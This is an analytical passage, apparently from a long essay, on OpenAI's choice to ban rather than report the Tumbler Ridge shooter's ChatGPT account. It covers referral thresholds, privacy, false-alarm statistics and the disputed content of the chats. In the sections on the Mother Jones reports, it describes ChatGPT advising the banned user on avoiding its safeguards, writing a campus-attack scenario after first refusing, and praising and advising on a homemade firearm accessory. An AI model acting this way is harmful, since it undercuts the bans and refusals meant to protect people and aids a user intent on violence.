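If many other accounts looked just as bad, the practitioners' reasoning would apply to those users too, and OpenAI would have had to refer them all. That would be an argument for a much lower reporting threshold for all users, and anyone making it would need to weigh the harm to everyone the police visited for no reason. Riedman avoids this difficulty by writing that Van Rootselaar used ChatGPT "to discuss the plot". The Journal's report, on which he relies, does not mention a plot. The decision would have been easy for anyone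 who had known of a plot in June 2025. The staff who wanted to call the police had to argue from less definite evidence, namely violent scenarios and their own reading of them.

OpenAI has since accepted part of their case. The company had begun working on the looser criteria that O'Leary described before the attack took place, and by adopting them it in effect admitted that the old rule could miss dangerous people. That is easier to establish than the claim that OpenAI's leaders misapplied the rule to Van Rootselaar.

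## The case for banning the account and going no further

OpenAI's main defence is that the case did not meet its threshold for referral to police, which required a credible and imminent risk. The company also told The Wall Street Journal that it weighs the risk of violence against users' privacy and the distress that unnecessary police involvement may cause individuals and families. In BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy*, the company called this problem "overenforcement" and said it could distress young people and their families. Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, a post by the victims' law firm, cites a similar statement to the Globe and Mail about a young person's distress if officers showed up unannounced.

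OpenAI made these statements about its general policy after the attack. They don't show that anyone mentioned privacy or a frightened teenager during the June 2025 debate. Kwon, who came closer to describing the work itself, told NPR that his investigators and lawyers try to apply set standards to "really difficult and complex situations" while protecting users' privacy. He denied that political or public-relations factors played any part.

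A ban has advantages over a referral. It takes ChatGPT away from the user and, as OpenAI put it in April, makes clear that they have crossed a line. If the reviewers have made a mistake, the user can appeal. OpenAI cannot undo a referral in the same way, because the police decide what happens once they have the user's name and conversations. Sticking to a fixed threshold also treats users more evenly than calling the police whenever enough staff are alarmed.

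Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, gave the company its most prominent outside support. In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, Geist (2026) argued that people should judge OpenAI by its processes and whether it followed them. He told BetaKit that the company's approach "sounds quite reasonable", though he thought that in hindsight a report would have been better. But he also complained that a minister had to meet executives just to learn the company's safety policies. By his own test, outsiders can't clear OpenAI without knowing those policies and how its leaders applied them, so his argument supports a high threshold for reporting more than it supports this particular decision.

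Threat-assessment practitioners are wary of such reasoning. One who works in American law enforcement told Mother Jones that organizations document a concern, run into internal policy hurdles, worry about making a wrongful report and "talk themselves out of it". The weight of that criticism depends on how common and how harmful wrongful reports are.

### What people confide in a chatbot

Altman (2025) argued in *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* that conversations with AI need the same level of protection as conversations with a doctor or lawyer. People tell chatbots things they might be ashamed to tell a friend, and someone frightened by their own violent thoughts may be better off writing about them than keeping them secret. In *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?*, Robert Diab, a law professor at Thompson Rivers University in British Columbia, fears that such conversations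 would change or stop if users thought anything they said could trigger a police report. Some of the people who stopped talking about their thoughts would be those who most needed help, and OpenAI would no longer see the warning signs.

However, Altman made exceptions to confidentiality for threats to someone's life and plans to harm others, which OpenAI might escalate for human review. So both sides accept that some conversations should not stay confidential. They disagree about how much evidence of danger justifies an exception, and about when the police should see the conversations too.

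Geist told BetaKit that people would be reluctant to have Google monitor their emails and report on them, and that he sees no significant difference with a chatbot. Since technology companies handle almost everything people write, he expects a low reporting standard for chatbots would spread to text messages and stored documents. Mike Zajko, a sociologist at the University of British Columbia, told BetaKit that AI companies already hold vast amounts of sensitive information and have great discretion over it. He thinks requiring them to share it with police would worsen existing surveillance concerns.

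These are good arguments against routine reporting, and Geist, Zajko and Diab were mainly opposing a new legal duty. The arguments are weaker as a defence of what OpenAI did in June 2025. Its software had already scanned Van Rootselaar's conversations, and its staff had read and debated them. A referral would have passed them to police, who can search a home or make an arrest. That would have been a serious further intrusion, but a single referral after close review is much narrower than reporting on everyone's email.

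She was probably 17, which further weakens the privacy argument. In the same post, Altman wrote that OpenAI puts safety "ahead of privacy and freedom for teens". He promised that if a user under 18 had suicidal thoughts, the company would try to contact the parents and, if it could not reach them, would contact the authorities in cases of imminent harm. The post dates from September 2025, three months after the ban, when OpenAI was still building a system to estimate users' ages, so it does not show what rule applied in June. But it makes it hard for the company to rely heavily on a teenager's privacy now.

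The worry about distress is different because it concerns the young person's welfare. But the feared distress comes from police coming to the home, so it is not a reason to avoid contacting a parent more quietly. OpenAI may have had no way to reach a parent, since it only introduced linked parental accounts that autumn.

### Why most referrals could be false alarms

Michael German, the former FBI agent who warned Mother Jones about false alarms, thinks AI companies should be liable when their products encourage people to do harm. But his warning supports the caution of OpenAI's leaders. Very few people who write about violence go on to attack anyone. If nearly everyone under review is harmless, even careful reviewers will mostly refer harmless people to police. Statisticians call this the base-rate problem. The base rate here is the share of accounts under review that belong to future attackers.

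The share of referrals that are correct depends on three numbers:

share correct = (b × h) ÷ (b × h + (1 − b) × w)

Here *b* is the base rate, *h* is the share of future attackers whom reviewers pick out, and *w* is the share of everyone else whom they wrongly pick out.

In a hypothetical example, reviewers examine 10,000 accounts, 5 of which belong to future attackers. They refer 4 of the 5 attackers to police, but they also wrongly refer 2% of the other 9,995 users, which is about 200 people. Only 4 of the roughly 204 referrals are correct, so about 98% are false alarms, even though the reviewers judged 98% of the harmless users correctly.

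The table shows what happens when the inputs change. All of its numbers are invented.

| Change to the example | Future attackers in 10,000 | Attackers picked out | Others wrongly picked | Correct referrals | False alarms | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 80% | 2% | 4 | 200 | 2% |
| Reviewers miss no attackers | 5 | 100% | 2% | 5 | 200 | 2.4% |
| Reviewers make a tenth of the wrong picks | 5 | 80% | 0.2% | 4 | 20 | 17% |
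| Attackers are ten times as common | 50 | 80% | 2% | 40 | 199 | 17% |
| Attackers are ten times as common, with a tenth of the wrong picks | 50 | 80% | 0.2% | 40 | 20 | 67% |
| Reviewers apply a stricter test | 5 | 40% | 0.2% | 2 | 20 | 9% |

Catching every attacker would barely raise the share of referrals that are correct, because reviewers miss only one. It would help much more to refer fewer harmless people, or to screen accounts better beforehand so that attackers make up more of those under review. For half the referrals in the original example to be correct, reviewers could wrongly refer only about one harmless user in 2,500.

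The stricter test in the last row resembles the leaders' position. Under it, reviewers refer 180 fewer harmless people but miss three of the five attackers instead of one. Anyone defending the June 2025 threshold has to accept misses like these in exchange for fewer false alarms.

Nobody outside OpenAI can put real numbers into the formula, and the company may not be able to either. The June 2025 account was also not a random pick from the 10,000, because it had reached a staff debate. Each stage of screening before that debate probably left a group in which dangerous users were more common. Even so, 50 attackers in 10,000 accounts would be only one in 200, and the true rate among debated cases could be higher or lower.

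The calculation also counts every referral about someone who would not have attacked others as a failure. If police found a suicidal teenager and got them to a doctor, that would count as a false alarm, even though the visit was useful. Actual false alarms are also hard to count, because when police visit someone who then never attacks anyone, it may be impossible to tell whether the person was harmless or the visit changed their mind.

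### What monitoring in schools has turned up

American schools have used software for years to scan what young people write. *Schools are using AI to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025) examined records from Lawrence, Kansas, where a program called Gaggle alerted the school district to more than 1,200 incidents in ten months. Officials judged almost two-thirds to be nonissues, including over 200 alerts about homework. One student said the software had flagged her for editing a friend's college essay that contained the words "mental health".

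These alerts are closer to OpenAI's flags than to its referrals, since school staff still had to decide how to respond. They covered nudity and self-harm as well as violence, and officials judged whether each one deserved attention without knowing whether the student would later hurt anyone. The Lawrence figure is therefore good evidence that software misreads context, but it is a poor guide to how often OpenAI's human reviewers would be wrong. The district's officials said the program had also detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence.

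The companies publish little that would show how well such systems work, and Lurye reported that they don't disclose their false-alert rates. Gaggle claims to have saved 5,790 students' lives between 2018 and 2023. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, dismissed that number as based on "shaky metrics" that Gaggle designed itself.

One case Lurye described shows how badly a false alarm can end. In Tennessee in 2023, friends teased a 13-year-old girl about her tan and called her Mexican. She answered with an offensive joke about killing Mexicans on Thursday, which Gaggle flagged. Police arrested her that morning. According to her family, officers interrogated and strip-searched her and kept her in a cell overnight, and her parents could not speak to her until the next day. A court then ordered eight weeks of house arrest. Gaggle's chief executive said the school should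 have treated the joke as "a teachable moment", but state law required schools to report any threat of mass violence to the police immediately.

Another case is closer to OpenAI's position because a technology company contacted the authorities itself. A teenage girl joked about school shootings in a private post on Snapchat. Snapchat's software detected the joke, the company alerted the FBI, and police arrested her at school within hours.

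### What can happen when police visit

Canada's record of policing people in mental-health crises makes OpenAI's worry about unannounced officers more credible. *Policing Interactions With Persons With Mental Illness*, a University of the Fraser Valley study of RCMP work in British Columbia, notes that mental-health training for Canadian police has been limited and often impractical. Officers may arrest a person in crisis or take them to a hospital, where a doctor may promptly release them. The study concludes that police are not the best people to lead the response, and that early evidence favours teams pairing an officer with a mental-health expert.

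Bill Pringle, who has bipolar disorder and has attempted suicide eight times, told HuffPost Canada that police have always been the first to arrive and save his life. But he said officers in Vancouver once accused him of seeking attention, refused to call an ambulance and took him to the hospital in handcuffs.

A small number of police encounters are fatal. Crosby, McClelland and colleagues (2025), in *Tracking (In)Justice*, counted 745 deaths in Canada between 2000 and 2023 in encounters where police intentionally used force. The average rose from 23.3 deaths a year in the first half to 38.8 in the second, faster than the population grew. Better reporting may explain some of the rise, and the researchers do not claim that force caused every death. Global News' *‘Last resort’* cites a 2021 study in which 75% of civilians who died in police encounters were in a mental-health crisis or under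 the influence of a substance.

That 75% is a share of deaths, so it does not show how dangerous a typical visit is. To work that out, researchers would need to know how many wellness checks (visits to see whether someone is safe) police make and how many end in a death. Crosby and colleagues list the number of people killed in wellness calls among the basic facts that cannot be determined from Canada's data.

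The best evidence that most visits end peacefully is the RCMP's own *2024 Police Intervention Options Report*, which says officers resolve 99.9% of all occurrences without a "police intervention option", roughly the use of force. That figure covers every kind of call, including many where nobody is in distress, so the rate for mental-health calls could be considerably lower. It also relies on officers' reports of their own conduct, made on a form that Public Safety Canada's *Police Intervention and Wellness Checks* (2020) describes as a tool to help them explain the circumstances.

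### How much of the case survives the replies

People who favour a referral can answer that a check does much less harm than a criminal charge. The Hamilton Police Services Board in Ontario reported that its mobile crisis team answered 3,263 mental-health calls in 2025 and apprehended the person in 15.4% of them. If a referral to the RCMP usually led to a visit like that, a false alarm would be unpleasant but bearable.

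In the invented example, there were 50 false alarms for every correct referral. German also warned that police often respond badly to the reports they get. If they prevented only one in ten of the attacks they heard about, there would be 500 false alarms for each attack prevented. At Hamilton's rate, police would take about 77 of those 500 people into custody. Hamilton's team was answering calls about people in crisis, so the rate might be lower for people who had only typed something violent. But Lurye found a similar pattern in Polk County, Florida, where nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years led to 72 involuntary hospitalizations.

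Many people would accept 500 visits and 77 detentions to stop an attack that killed eight people, and for them a low success rate is no reason not to refer a user to the police. Others would object that OpenAI had exposed 500 people's private conversations to the police and could not promise any of them a gentle visit. The argument that police checks do little harm therefore rebuts the claim that false alarms alone rule out a referral, but it fails where police respond as they did in Tennessee, and OpenAI has little control over how they respond.

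Another reply is that trained reviewers can rank cases and refer only the worst. OpenAI says its investigators use structured criteria, and the table shows how much a lower rate of wrong picks would help. Reviewers can tell that one account is more worrying than another without knowing the exact probability of an attack. But ranking works only if what attackers type distinguishes them from other users. Diab points out that even health professionals struggle to assess threats, although they may know a patient's psychiatric history, criminal record and access to weapons. OpenAI's reviewers usually have only the conversation. The reply is sound in principle, but OpenAI has published no evidence of how well its reviewers rank cases.

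The argument that OpenAI could have made more referrals strongly counters any suggestion that one more would have overwhelmed the police. The company was making only 15 to 30 a year. Tripling the higher number would have meant 90 cases a year for all the world's police forces combined, and in 2026 OpenAI made more than twice that many referrals in three months. Diab's concern about overburdened police applies to a law that would push every AI company to over-report, but hardly to a few dozen extra cases.

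But even with spare capacity, Van Rootselaar's account would not necessarily have belonged among the extra cases. That depends on how many other accounts looked just as worrying. Diab reports that the company assured Solomon in early March 2026 that it would re-examine past cases under its new protocols. The number of cases it then referred to police would help indicate how many similar users it had banned without telling anyone.

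## What the June 2025 conversations showed

As of 5 December 2026, the public had not seen the full logs of the June 2025 account. Jacqueline Scott Corley, the US district judge hearing the victims' lawsuits, had ordered their release for 8 December, according to The Canadian Press. Most people outside OpenAI and the lawsuits were therefore relying on someone else's description when they argued that the flagged chats revealed a credible and imminent danger, or that they were violent fantasy without a plan.

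### Three descriptions of the same chats

The earliest description came from the Journal's sources, who said the conversations included scenarios involving gun violence and took place over several days. "Scenario" could mean a short story, a fantasy about classmates or a rehearsal for an attack. The duration makes a passing joke unlikely, but it doesn't help much in choosing among these three. Mother Jones (2026) referred in April to "extensive activity", which suggests there were also many messages, though its account largely followed the Journal's.

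OpenAI has mostly described what the chats lacked. The company told 1130 NewsRadio, a Vancouver station, that the activity did not appear to show the imminent and credible risk its threshold required. In a letter a few days later, O'Leary made a narrower denial, saying only that the company had not seen credible and imminent *planning*. Some news reports have since combined the two statements. eWEEK's *OpenAI Discovers Mass Shooter's Secret ChatGPT Account* gives the company's reason as the lack of a credible and imminent "plan", which makes the old rule sound stricter than it was.

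None of these statements calls the conversations fiction or harmless. CP24 (2026) reported that OpenAI had investigated the account over uses that raised alarm about possible violent intentions, but could describe those uses only as "unspecified".

The victims' lawyers make the strongest claim. OPB reported that one of the April complaints alleges OpenAI's system flagged the account for "gun violence activity and planning". The lawyers also allege that the Intelligence and Investigations team found a credible threat to real people, which would mean the team thought the conversations were about more than invented characters. But neither phrase is quoted from a message, and the "activity and planning" category could include users who had done only one of the two.

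The descriptions conflict less than they seem to. OpenAI could truthfully say the case fell short of its threshold for reporting to police even if its investigators had judged the threat credible, as long as nobody thought it was imminent. The clearest conflict is over planning, which the label in the complaint includes and O'Leary's letter appears to deny. But denying "credible and imminent planning" does not rule out vague or distant plans.

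### The transcripts Mother Jones reported in September

Mother Jones published its first article on the conversations on 24 September 2026. The Canadian Press pointed out that the article does not disclose its sources, but the article's reporter, Mark Follman, partly explained them the next day. *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) reports that Follman told CTV News he had reviewed "significant portions" of Van Rootselaar's ChatGPT history and spoken with multiple people who knew about the matter. Reading the chats himself is much better than hearing about them second-hand, but he described seeing only portions, and whoever supplied them may have chosen which ones he saw.

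Corley's ruling gives the article some support. She refused to keep all the logs secret partly because media coverage had already made many of the conversations public. She is unlikely to have written that if she thought the published passages were invented. But she was ruling on secrecy and did not certify any passage as accurate.

Follman described material from both ChatGPT accounts, but only some of it can be dated. According to the article, Van Rootselaar used the second account to describe what had happened to the first, and ChatGPT advised her on avoiding its safeguards, so that exchange must have followed the ban. OpenAI says it found the second account only after the RCMP had named her, as reported in paNOW's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026). If so, nothing in that account could have informed the June decision.

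Her last exchanges with ChatGPT, on the day of the attack, were about when school shootings tend to happen. They took place almost eight months after the ban.

In another passage, ChatGPT first refused to write a scenario about an attack on a college campus, then wrote one. The order of events in Vennavally-Rao's story suggests that this exchange also came from the second account, though the story gives no date for it.

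Follman told CTV that the accounts contained discussions of firearms and explosives, long fantasies about mass killings and talk of becoming notorious. Van Rootselaar had also uploaded graphic images of violence and self-harm. But Follman was describing both accounts together, and his remarks don't show how much of this came from the first account. If reviewers saw this material in June 2025, it would strengthen the dissenting employees' case, because a wish for notoriety is a motive, which makes a fantasy more worrying.

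Follman said he had spent months sending OpenAI detailed questions and asking for interviews, and that the company declined to answer any of his questions about the reporting, including whether its systems had ever flagged the second account.

### The November report

Follman's second article for Mother Jones appeared in late November. It quotes several unnamed sources, according to The Canadian Press, and describes ChatGPT praising a firearm accessory that Van Rootselaar had made and later giving her advice about it.

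The date of the conversations about firearm parts matters more than that of any other passage, because the published descriptions of the June chats give no sign that she had the means to carry out an attack. If reviewers had read in June that she was making firearm parts, they would have found it much harder to treat her scenarios as imagination. *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons* (Joveski, 2026) places the conversations in "the months leading up to" the February shooting. That could include the previous June, but it more naturally means the autumn and winter, after the ban.

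The newsletter Armed with Reason (2026), in *GVPanorama*, quotes a sentence from the article saying that she also discussed homemade explosives, suicide and narrative fantasies about mass shootings "during the same time period". The newsletter's own summary claims that ChatGPT's advice helped her build the guns and plan the attack. That goes beyond what the quoted sentence and The Canadian Press' account support, because they refer to an accessory rather than a gun, and to narrative fantasies that were not necessarily plans.

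Follman also wrote *How ChatGPT Advised the Tumbler Ridge Shooter* (2026) for The Tyee, a Canadian news site, in early November. Three articles by one reporter do not corroborate each other the way separate reporting by three people would. OpenAI was already fighting in court to keep the logs sealed when the second Mother Jones article came out.

The table sets out what the available accounts establish about each group of passages.

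| Content | Date | Account | Where the description comes from | Available to reviewers in June 2025? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gun-violence scenarios | Several days, by June 2025 | June 2025 account | The Journal's unnamed sources | Yes |
| Exchange about the ban | After the ban | Second account | Follman's review of the logs and his sources | No |
| Scenario about a college campus | Not given | Probably the second account | The same | Probably not |
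| Firearms, explosives, fantasies of mass killing, notoriety, violent images | Not given | Not separated | The same | Unknown |
| Timing of school shootings | 10 February 2026 | Second account, since OpenAI had banned the other | The same | No |
| Homemade firearm accessory | "Months leading up to" the attack | Not given | Follman's unnamed sources | Probably not |
| Explosives, suicide and narrative fantasies | "The same time period" | Not given | The November article | Unknown |

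The gun-violence scenarios are the only passages known to have been among the evidence staff debated, and they are also the ones the public knows least about. The later chats may show that Van Rootselaar was dangerous and that the employees who feared violence were right about her, but they cannot show that OpenAI's leaders should have known this in June.

One detail in Corley's ruling may bear more directly on the June conversations. She wrote that a central issue in the lawsuits is how ChatGPT responded to someone who "identified herself as a minor struggling with mental health issues". The Canadian Press' report doesn't date this statement or link it to either account. Van Rootselaar's age doesn't help date it either, because the age of majority in British Columbia is 19. If her usually reported birth date of 4 August 2007 is right, she could truthfully have called herself a minor at any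 time up to the attack.

If it was in the June 2025 account, reviewers could have known they were dealing with a troubled teenager. That would have given them another reason to think someone should check on her, and it would have weakened any comparison with an adult writing crime fiction, though it would not have shown that she had a plan.

### Reading the chats after the attack

People who know how something turned out tend to overestimate how predictable it was. Psychologists call this hindsight bias. A reader who knows that Van Rootselaar killed eight people will find it hard not to read her scenarios as preparation, even if many harmless users have written similar ones.

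Suppose, using invented numbers, that OpenAI examines 10,000 accounts, of which 50 belong to future attackers. A certain kind of violent passage appears in 60% of the attackers' accounts and 20% of the others. So 30 attackers have written such a passage, and so have 1,990 people who will never attack anyone. A reviewer who finds one should become more worried, because it is three times as common among attackers. But only 30 of the 2,020 people who wrote one are attackers, or about 1.5%. After an attack, everyone knows that the author was one of the 30, so the same passage looks like a warning that only a careless reviewer could have missed.

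Descriptions of the June chats may have grown stronger. In February, Christian wrote in Futurism that OpenAI's system had flagged "disturbing conversations" (*OpenAI Flagged a Mass Shooter’s Troubling Conversations With ChatGPT Before the Incident*). Seven months later, after the September article came out, Dupré (2026) wrote on the same site that the flagged logs contained "disturbingly graphic descriptions of mass violence" (*OpenAI Tried to Hide ChatGPT Giving Extremely Specific Advice*). Dupré attributed this to the Journal, whose sources had described scenarios involving gun violence. A police application to a Canadian court, as summarized by CFJC Today, went further and referred to a chat in June, eight months before the attack, "that could have been related to the school shooting".

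The people closest to the decision could also misremember it. The Journal's sources spoke after the attack, when an employee who had been mildly worried in June might remember being certain. A leader who voted against calling the police has an incentive to play down the warning signs, and might remember the messages as vaguer than they were.

But hindsight does not account for the whole complaint against OpenAI. If the Journal's sources are right, some employees urged leaders to call the police in June 2025, when nobody knew there would be an attack. Those employees may now exaggerate how alarmed they were, but their alarm came before the attack. They and the leaders apparently reached different conclusions without the benefit of hindsight, so it is fair to ask which conclusion was more reasonable on the evidence they had. The outcome shows who was right about Van Rootselaar, but not whether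 the evidence available in June 2025 supported that conclusion.

### What it means that OpenAI would refer the account today

In her February letter, quoted in *Tumbler Ridge shooter had second ChatGPT account, OpenAI reveals*, O'Leary wrote that "with the benefit of our continued learnings" OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account to police if it discovered the account now. Critics can take this as an admission that the company made the wrong decision. The company certainly now thinks police should hear about such a case, but it could have reached that view in two ways.

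One possible explanation is that only the rule changed. In June the reviewers could have noticed everything important in the conversations, correctly concluded that the messages did not meet a strict threshold, and banned the account. Under the looser criteria, the same reading of the messages would lead them to refer the account. If so, the threshold was at fault, and the leaders applied it properly.

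The other possibility is that the interpretation of the messages changed. Perhaps they contained signs of a credible and imminent risk that the leaders missed or played down, so the account met the old threshold too. Showing this would require applying the old rule to the conversations again and getting a different answer, which O'Leary did not claim OpenAI had done.

Both could be true, given her wording. "Continued learnings" might mean what OpenAI had learned about violent users in general or about this one. She was also writing after the killings, and two days after a meeting that federal ministers called "disappointing", which made a neutral second reading harder.

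The statement is good evidence that the rule changed, since O'Leary described the change in the same letter. It is also some weak evidence that the first reading was wrong, because even the looser criteria require a potential risk of imminent violence, so OpenAI now accepts that a reader could find one in those conversations. Earlier the same month, it had told a radio station that the activity did not appear to indicate an imminent and credible risk. The word "potential" may account for the difference. If it doesn't, OpenAI has also changed its mind about what the messages showed.

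### What the release can settle

OpenAI and Altman gave the court several reasons for keeping the logs sealed, including British Columbia's privacy law, the RCMP investigation and the Stored Communications Act, a US law that restricts the disclosure of electronic communications. Corley rejected them in an order of 3 December. She found that OpenAI had not shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT. She also noted that the RCMP had not asked for secrecy and that the province opposed it. In more than a month, nobody in British Columbia had asserted a privacy interest.

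The police have known of both accounts since at least 15 February, when the FBI told them OpenAI had located the accounts, according to court documents described by CFJC Today. In an application dated 6 March, Constable Jonathan Paquin wrote that OpenAI had voluntarily disclosed that the accounts contained relevant information, and asked for an order requiring the company to hand over material from them. Further description of the accounts is blacked out in the released documents. Little can be inferred from the word "relevant", because almost anything a killer wrote about violence is relevant to police after the killing.

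Only messages written before the ban are relevant to judging the June decision. The most important details to look for in them are a real person or place as a target, a date, and access to weapons. If several of these appear, OpenAI's description will be hard to defend even under the old threshold. Long stories about invented characters would count against the lawyers' description. First-person messages full of grievance but without a target or date would do little to settle the dispute, because the old and new criteria differ on such cases.

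The release will leave out conversations containing "tactical advice and operational guidance" on making explosives or other weapons. Corley withheld them at the plaintiffs' request and gave the parties 14 days to discuss how to file them under seal. The safety reasons are obvious, but these conversations are also the most likely to show whether Van Rootselaar had the means to attack anyone. If any date from before the ban, the public will be missing some of the best evidence on whether the danger was credible. The court could reduce the problem by publishing the date of each withheld conversation and the account it came from, without the contents.

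Even complete logs would show only what was in the account. Outsiders would need OpenAI's internal records or testimony from the people involved to learn which messages the reviewers opened and what they told the leaders about them.

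## Who made the decision and why

OpenAI has not named the people who decided against calling the police. The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, a summary of The Wall Street Journal's story, reports that staff urged "senior management" to call the police. That could mean Altman, Kwon, or Chris Lehane, the chief global affairs officer.

OpenAI's published rules don't show who made the decision. The August 2025 policy summary, *Helping people when they need it most*, gave reviewers the power to ban accounts but didn't specify who would make the final decision on a referral to police. So the reviewers could probably have banned Van Rootselaar on their own authority, but a referral may have needed approval from someone more senior.

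### Two accounts from the victims' lawyers

In complaints filed in April 2026, the lawyers allege that Altman and other leaders overruled the safety team to avoid setting a precedent and to protect a future stock-market listing.

Since September, the lawyers have alleged that Lehane's global affairs team overrode the investigators' recommendation to tell the RCMP, and that Altman ratified the decision. OPB describes Lehane, who is not a defendant, as a veteran political strategist whose team handles public relations, public policy and political relationships.

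The two accounts are compatible if Lehane was one of the "other leaders", but they differ on Altman's role. In April the lawyers said he overruled the safety team, and in September they said he approved a decision someone else had made. They may have found a new source in between, or developed a new theory from the same facts.

In the complaint of the seventh-grade teacher Deidre Rushlow, the lawyers allege "on information and belief" that the decision was made "by Lehane himself, or by someone in his chain of command". They do not claim to know exactly who decided. They seem to have inferred this from a broader allegation that Lehane and Altman approve decisions about whether to take safety concerns to the police. The inference fails if OpenAI didn't normally work that way in June 2025 or handled this case differently.

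The number of complaints adds little to the evidence because the same legal team, led by Jay Edelson, makes the allegation on behalf of the victims and their families. OPB counted 30 complaints in September, while Miller (2026), in *OpenAI PR team overrode safety concerns before Canada mass shooting, suits allege*, counted 20.

### How plausible the alleged motives are

The September complaints focus on OpenAI's image. According to Miller, the plaintiffs allege that the public relations team wanted to conceal ChatGPT's risks. MLex's *OpenAI puts image over safety, new lawsuits contend in Canadian mass shooting* (2026) quotes their claim that Altman and other leaders "knew what silence meant for the citizens of Tumbler Ridge" yet worried more about themselves. Taken literally, that means the leaders foresaw an attack on a particular town, which goes far beyond the gun-violence scenarios known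 to have been in the account.

A referral to the police is private, so it would have embarrassed OpenAI only if the public had found out. OPB quotes Edelson as saying that Lehane was focused on the fallout "if this becomes public". But a general fear of publicity doesn't explain why OpenAI didn't make this referral when it was already making 15 to 30 a year, any of which could also have become public. The lawyers could reply that leaders have little choice in an obvious emergency, while concern for the company's image can decide a borderline case. That is plausible, but they would need evidence that it happened here.

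Protecting OpenAI's image was also a reason to call the police. If the company investigated and banned a user without telling anyone, and the user then attacked people, the publicity would be much worse than anything a referral was likely to cause.

The same reply applies to the alleged worry about a stock-market listing. That allegation would be stronger if the lawyers could show that leaders were preparing to list the company in June 2025 and discussed the listing in connection with referrals to police.

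The alleged worry about precedent is easier to believe, partly because it would not necessarily reflect badly on OpenAI's leaders. Although the company already made referrals, making one that fell short of its threshold would have made the next similar case harder to refuse. A leader could have objected because more referrals would be expensive and embarrassing, or because OpenAI ought to treat similar users alike. Either concern could be described as one about "precedent", so even an email containing the word would need careful reading.

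### What Kwon denied

Kwon answered the September complaints in an emailed statement to NPR, which OPB published. He called it "absolutely false to say Chris Lehane was involved with our original referral decision". He said OpenAI's investigators report to him, not to Lehane, as does the legal department. He also denied that the people at the centre of these decisions fail to prioritize safety and that political or public-relations factors were involved.

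Kwon's denial is specific, and he is a named executive who should know. He also had a strong reason to be careful, because emails or testimony could expose the denial as false if Lehane did take part. But he was defending his employer and his own teams against a lawsuit, and he was not under oath. His statement is better evidence about who took part than about why they made the decision. He could know that Lehane was absent from the discussions, but he could not be as sure that nobody in them was thinking about the company's reputation.

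Kwon's published remarks leave several possibilities open. He complained of false claims about "individuals" who were not involved and called Lehane "just one example", but he did not name the others or say whether Altman approved the decision. He also did not directly address the lawyers' alternative claim that someone below Lehane made the decision. He described the reporting lines as they stood in September 2026, which may have been different 15 months earlier.

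If the reporting lines were the same when staff debated the account, Kwon was in charge of both the investigators and the lawyers. He would have been a natural choice to settle a disagreement between them, but he has not said that he did, and the reporting lines alone can't prove it.

O'Leary, a policy executive, explained the decision in a letter to Canadian ministers, but this is not evidence that policy staff had any say in June. Writing to governments is part of a policy executive's job, and the letter came after the attack.

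### What British Columbia's complaint adds

British Columbia sued on 21 September. According to Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*, the province told the court that company leadership had rejected an internal recommendation to notify police about conversations that staff considered dangerous. This matches what the families allege, but "company leadership" is too broad to help decide between the April and September versions.

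The province is also unlikely to have had much inside information. Attorney General Niki Sharma said when announcing the lawsuit that OpenAI had refused to give the province Van Rootselaar's chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). If the province didn't have the chats, it probably didn't have the staff's messages about them either. It could have taken the allegation from the Journal and the families' complaints, so its lawsuit is weak confirmation of either.

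The table shows what supports each claim. None of the lawyers' claims about the decision-makers appears to be based on a published internal document or a named witness.

| Claim | Who makes it | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Some staff urged a referral and leaders declined | The Journal, February 2026 | Unnamed witnesses |
| The Intelligence and Investigations team recommended telling the RCMP | Victims' lawyers | Untested allegation |
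| Altman and others overruled the team because of precedent and a listing | Victims' lawyers, April 2026 | Untested allegation |
| Lehane or someone under him decided, and Altman ratified it | Victims' lawyers, September 2026 | "Information and belief" |
| Leadership rejected an internal recommendation | British Columbia | Untested allegation |
| Lehane was not involved, and public relations played no part | Kwon | A named executive's unsworn statement |

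### The summer 2025 meeting

The best evidence about how OpenAI's departments thought about referrals comes from Wells's May 2026 Journal article, not the lawsuits. Wells reported that several departments met in summer 2025 to set criteria for referrals and went through about ten cases. The investigators wanted OpenAI to refer more users to the police. The legal team stressed users' privacy, as Altman had.

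"Summer 2025" is too vague to show whether the meeting came before or after the decision on Van Rootselaar. It probably came after, because OpenAI banned her account in June and most of the summer came later, but it could have taken place earlier in June.

If the meeting came before the decision, the leaders turned down this referral soon after hearing the investigators argue for more of them. If it came after, it cannot have influenced the decision, though the argument over Van Rootselaar's account may have been one reason for the meeting. Either way, the meeting is not a record of what anyone said about her.

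The meeting raises doubts about how firm the threshold was. OpenAI has explained the June decision by saying the case did not meet its test. If several departments were still working out the criteria that summer, the leaders may have had more room for judgment than that explanation suggests. They could have met only to agree on how to apply a settled test, but that would still mean people at OpenAI disagreed about what "credible" and "imminent" required.

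Wells's account fits Kwon's version better than the lawyers' September version, because it describes a disagreement between investigators and lawyers, both of whom Kwon says report to him, in which the objection to more referrals was privacy. It doesn't rule out involvement by the global affairs team, which could have been one of the departments at the meeting or could have intervened in particular cases. A legal department's concern for privacy may also be partly a concern about lawsuits, since users might sue if their conversations went to the police without good reason.

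The Journal also reported on a case in Tennessee that OpenAI referred to police and one in Texas that it did not. The Tennessee case is separate from that of the 13-year-old girl whose joke Gaggle detected. The Tennessee referral is further evidence that the company had no blanket policy against reporting users to police. The Texas case suggests that Van Rootselaar was not the only worrying user whose conversations it did not report. To tell whether the leaders applied the same standard to all three cases, an outsider would need to compare the conversations and what the reviewers knew about each user at the time.

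### What dissenting staff could do

The employees who wanted to call the police in June 2025 made their case to the company's leaders, who decided against it. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) gives the fullest description of what an employee can do after such a decision. It is dated 12 January, about seven months later, so it doesn't show which formal channels the dissenters had at the time.

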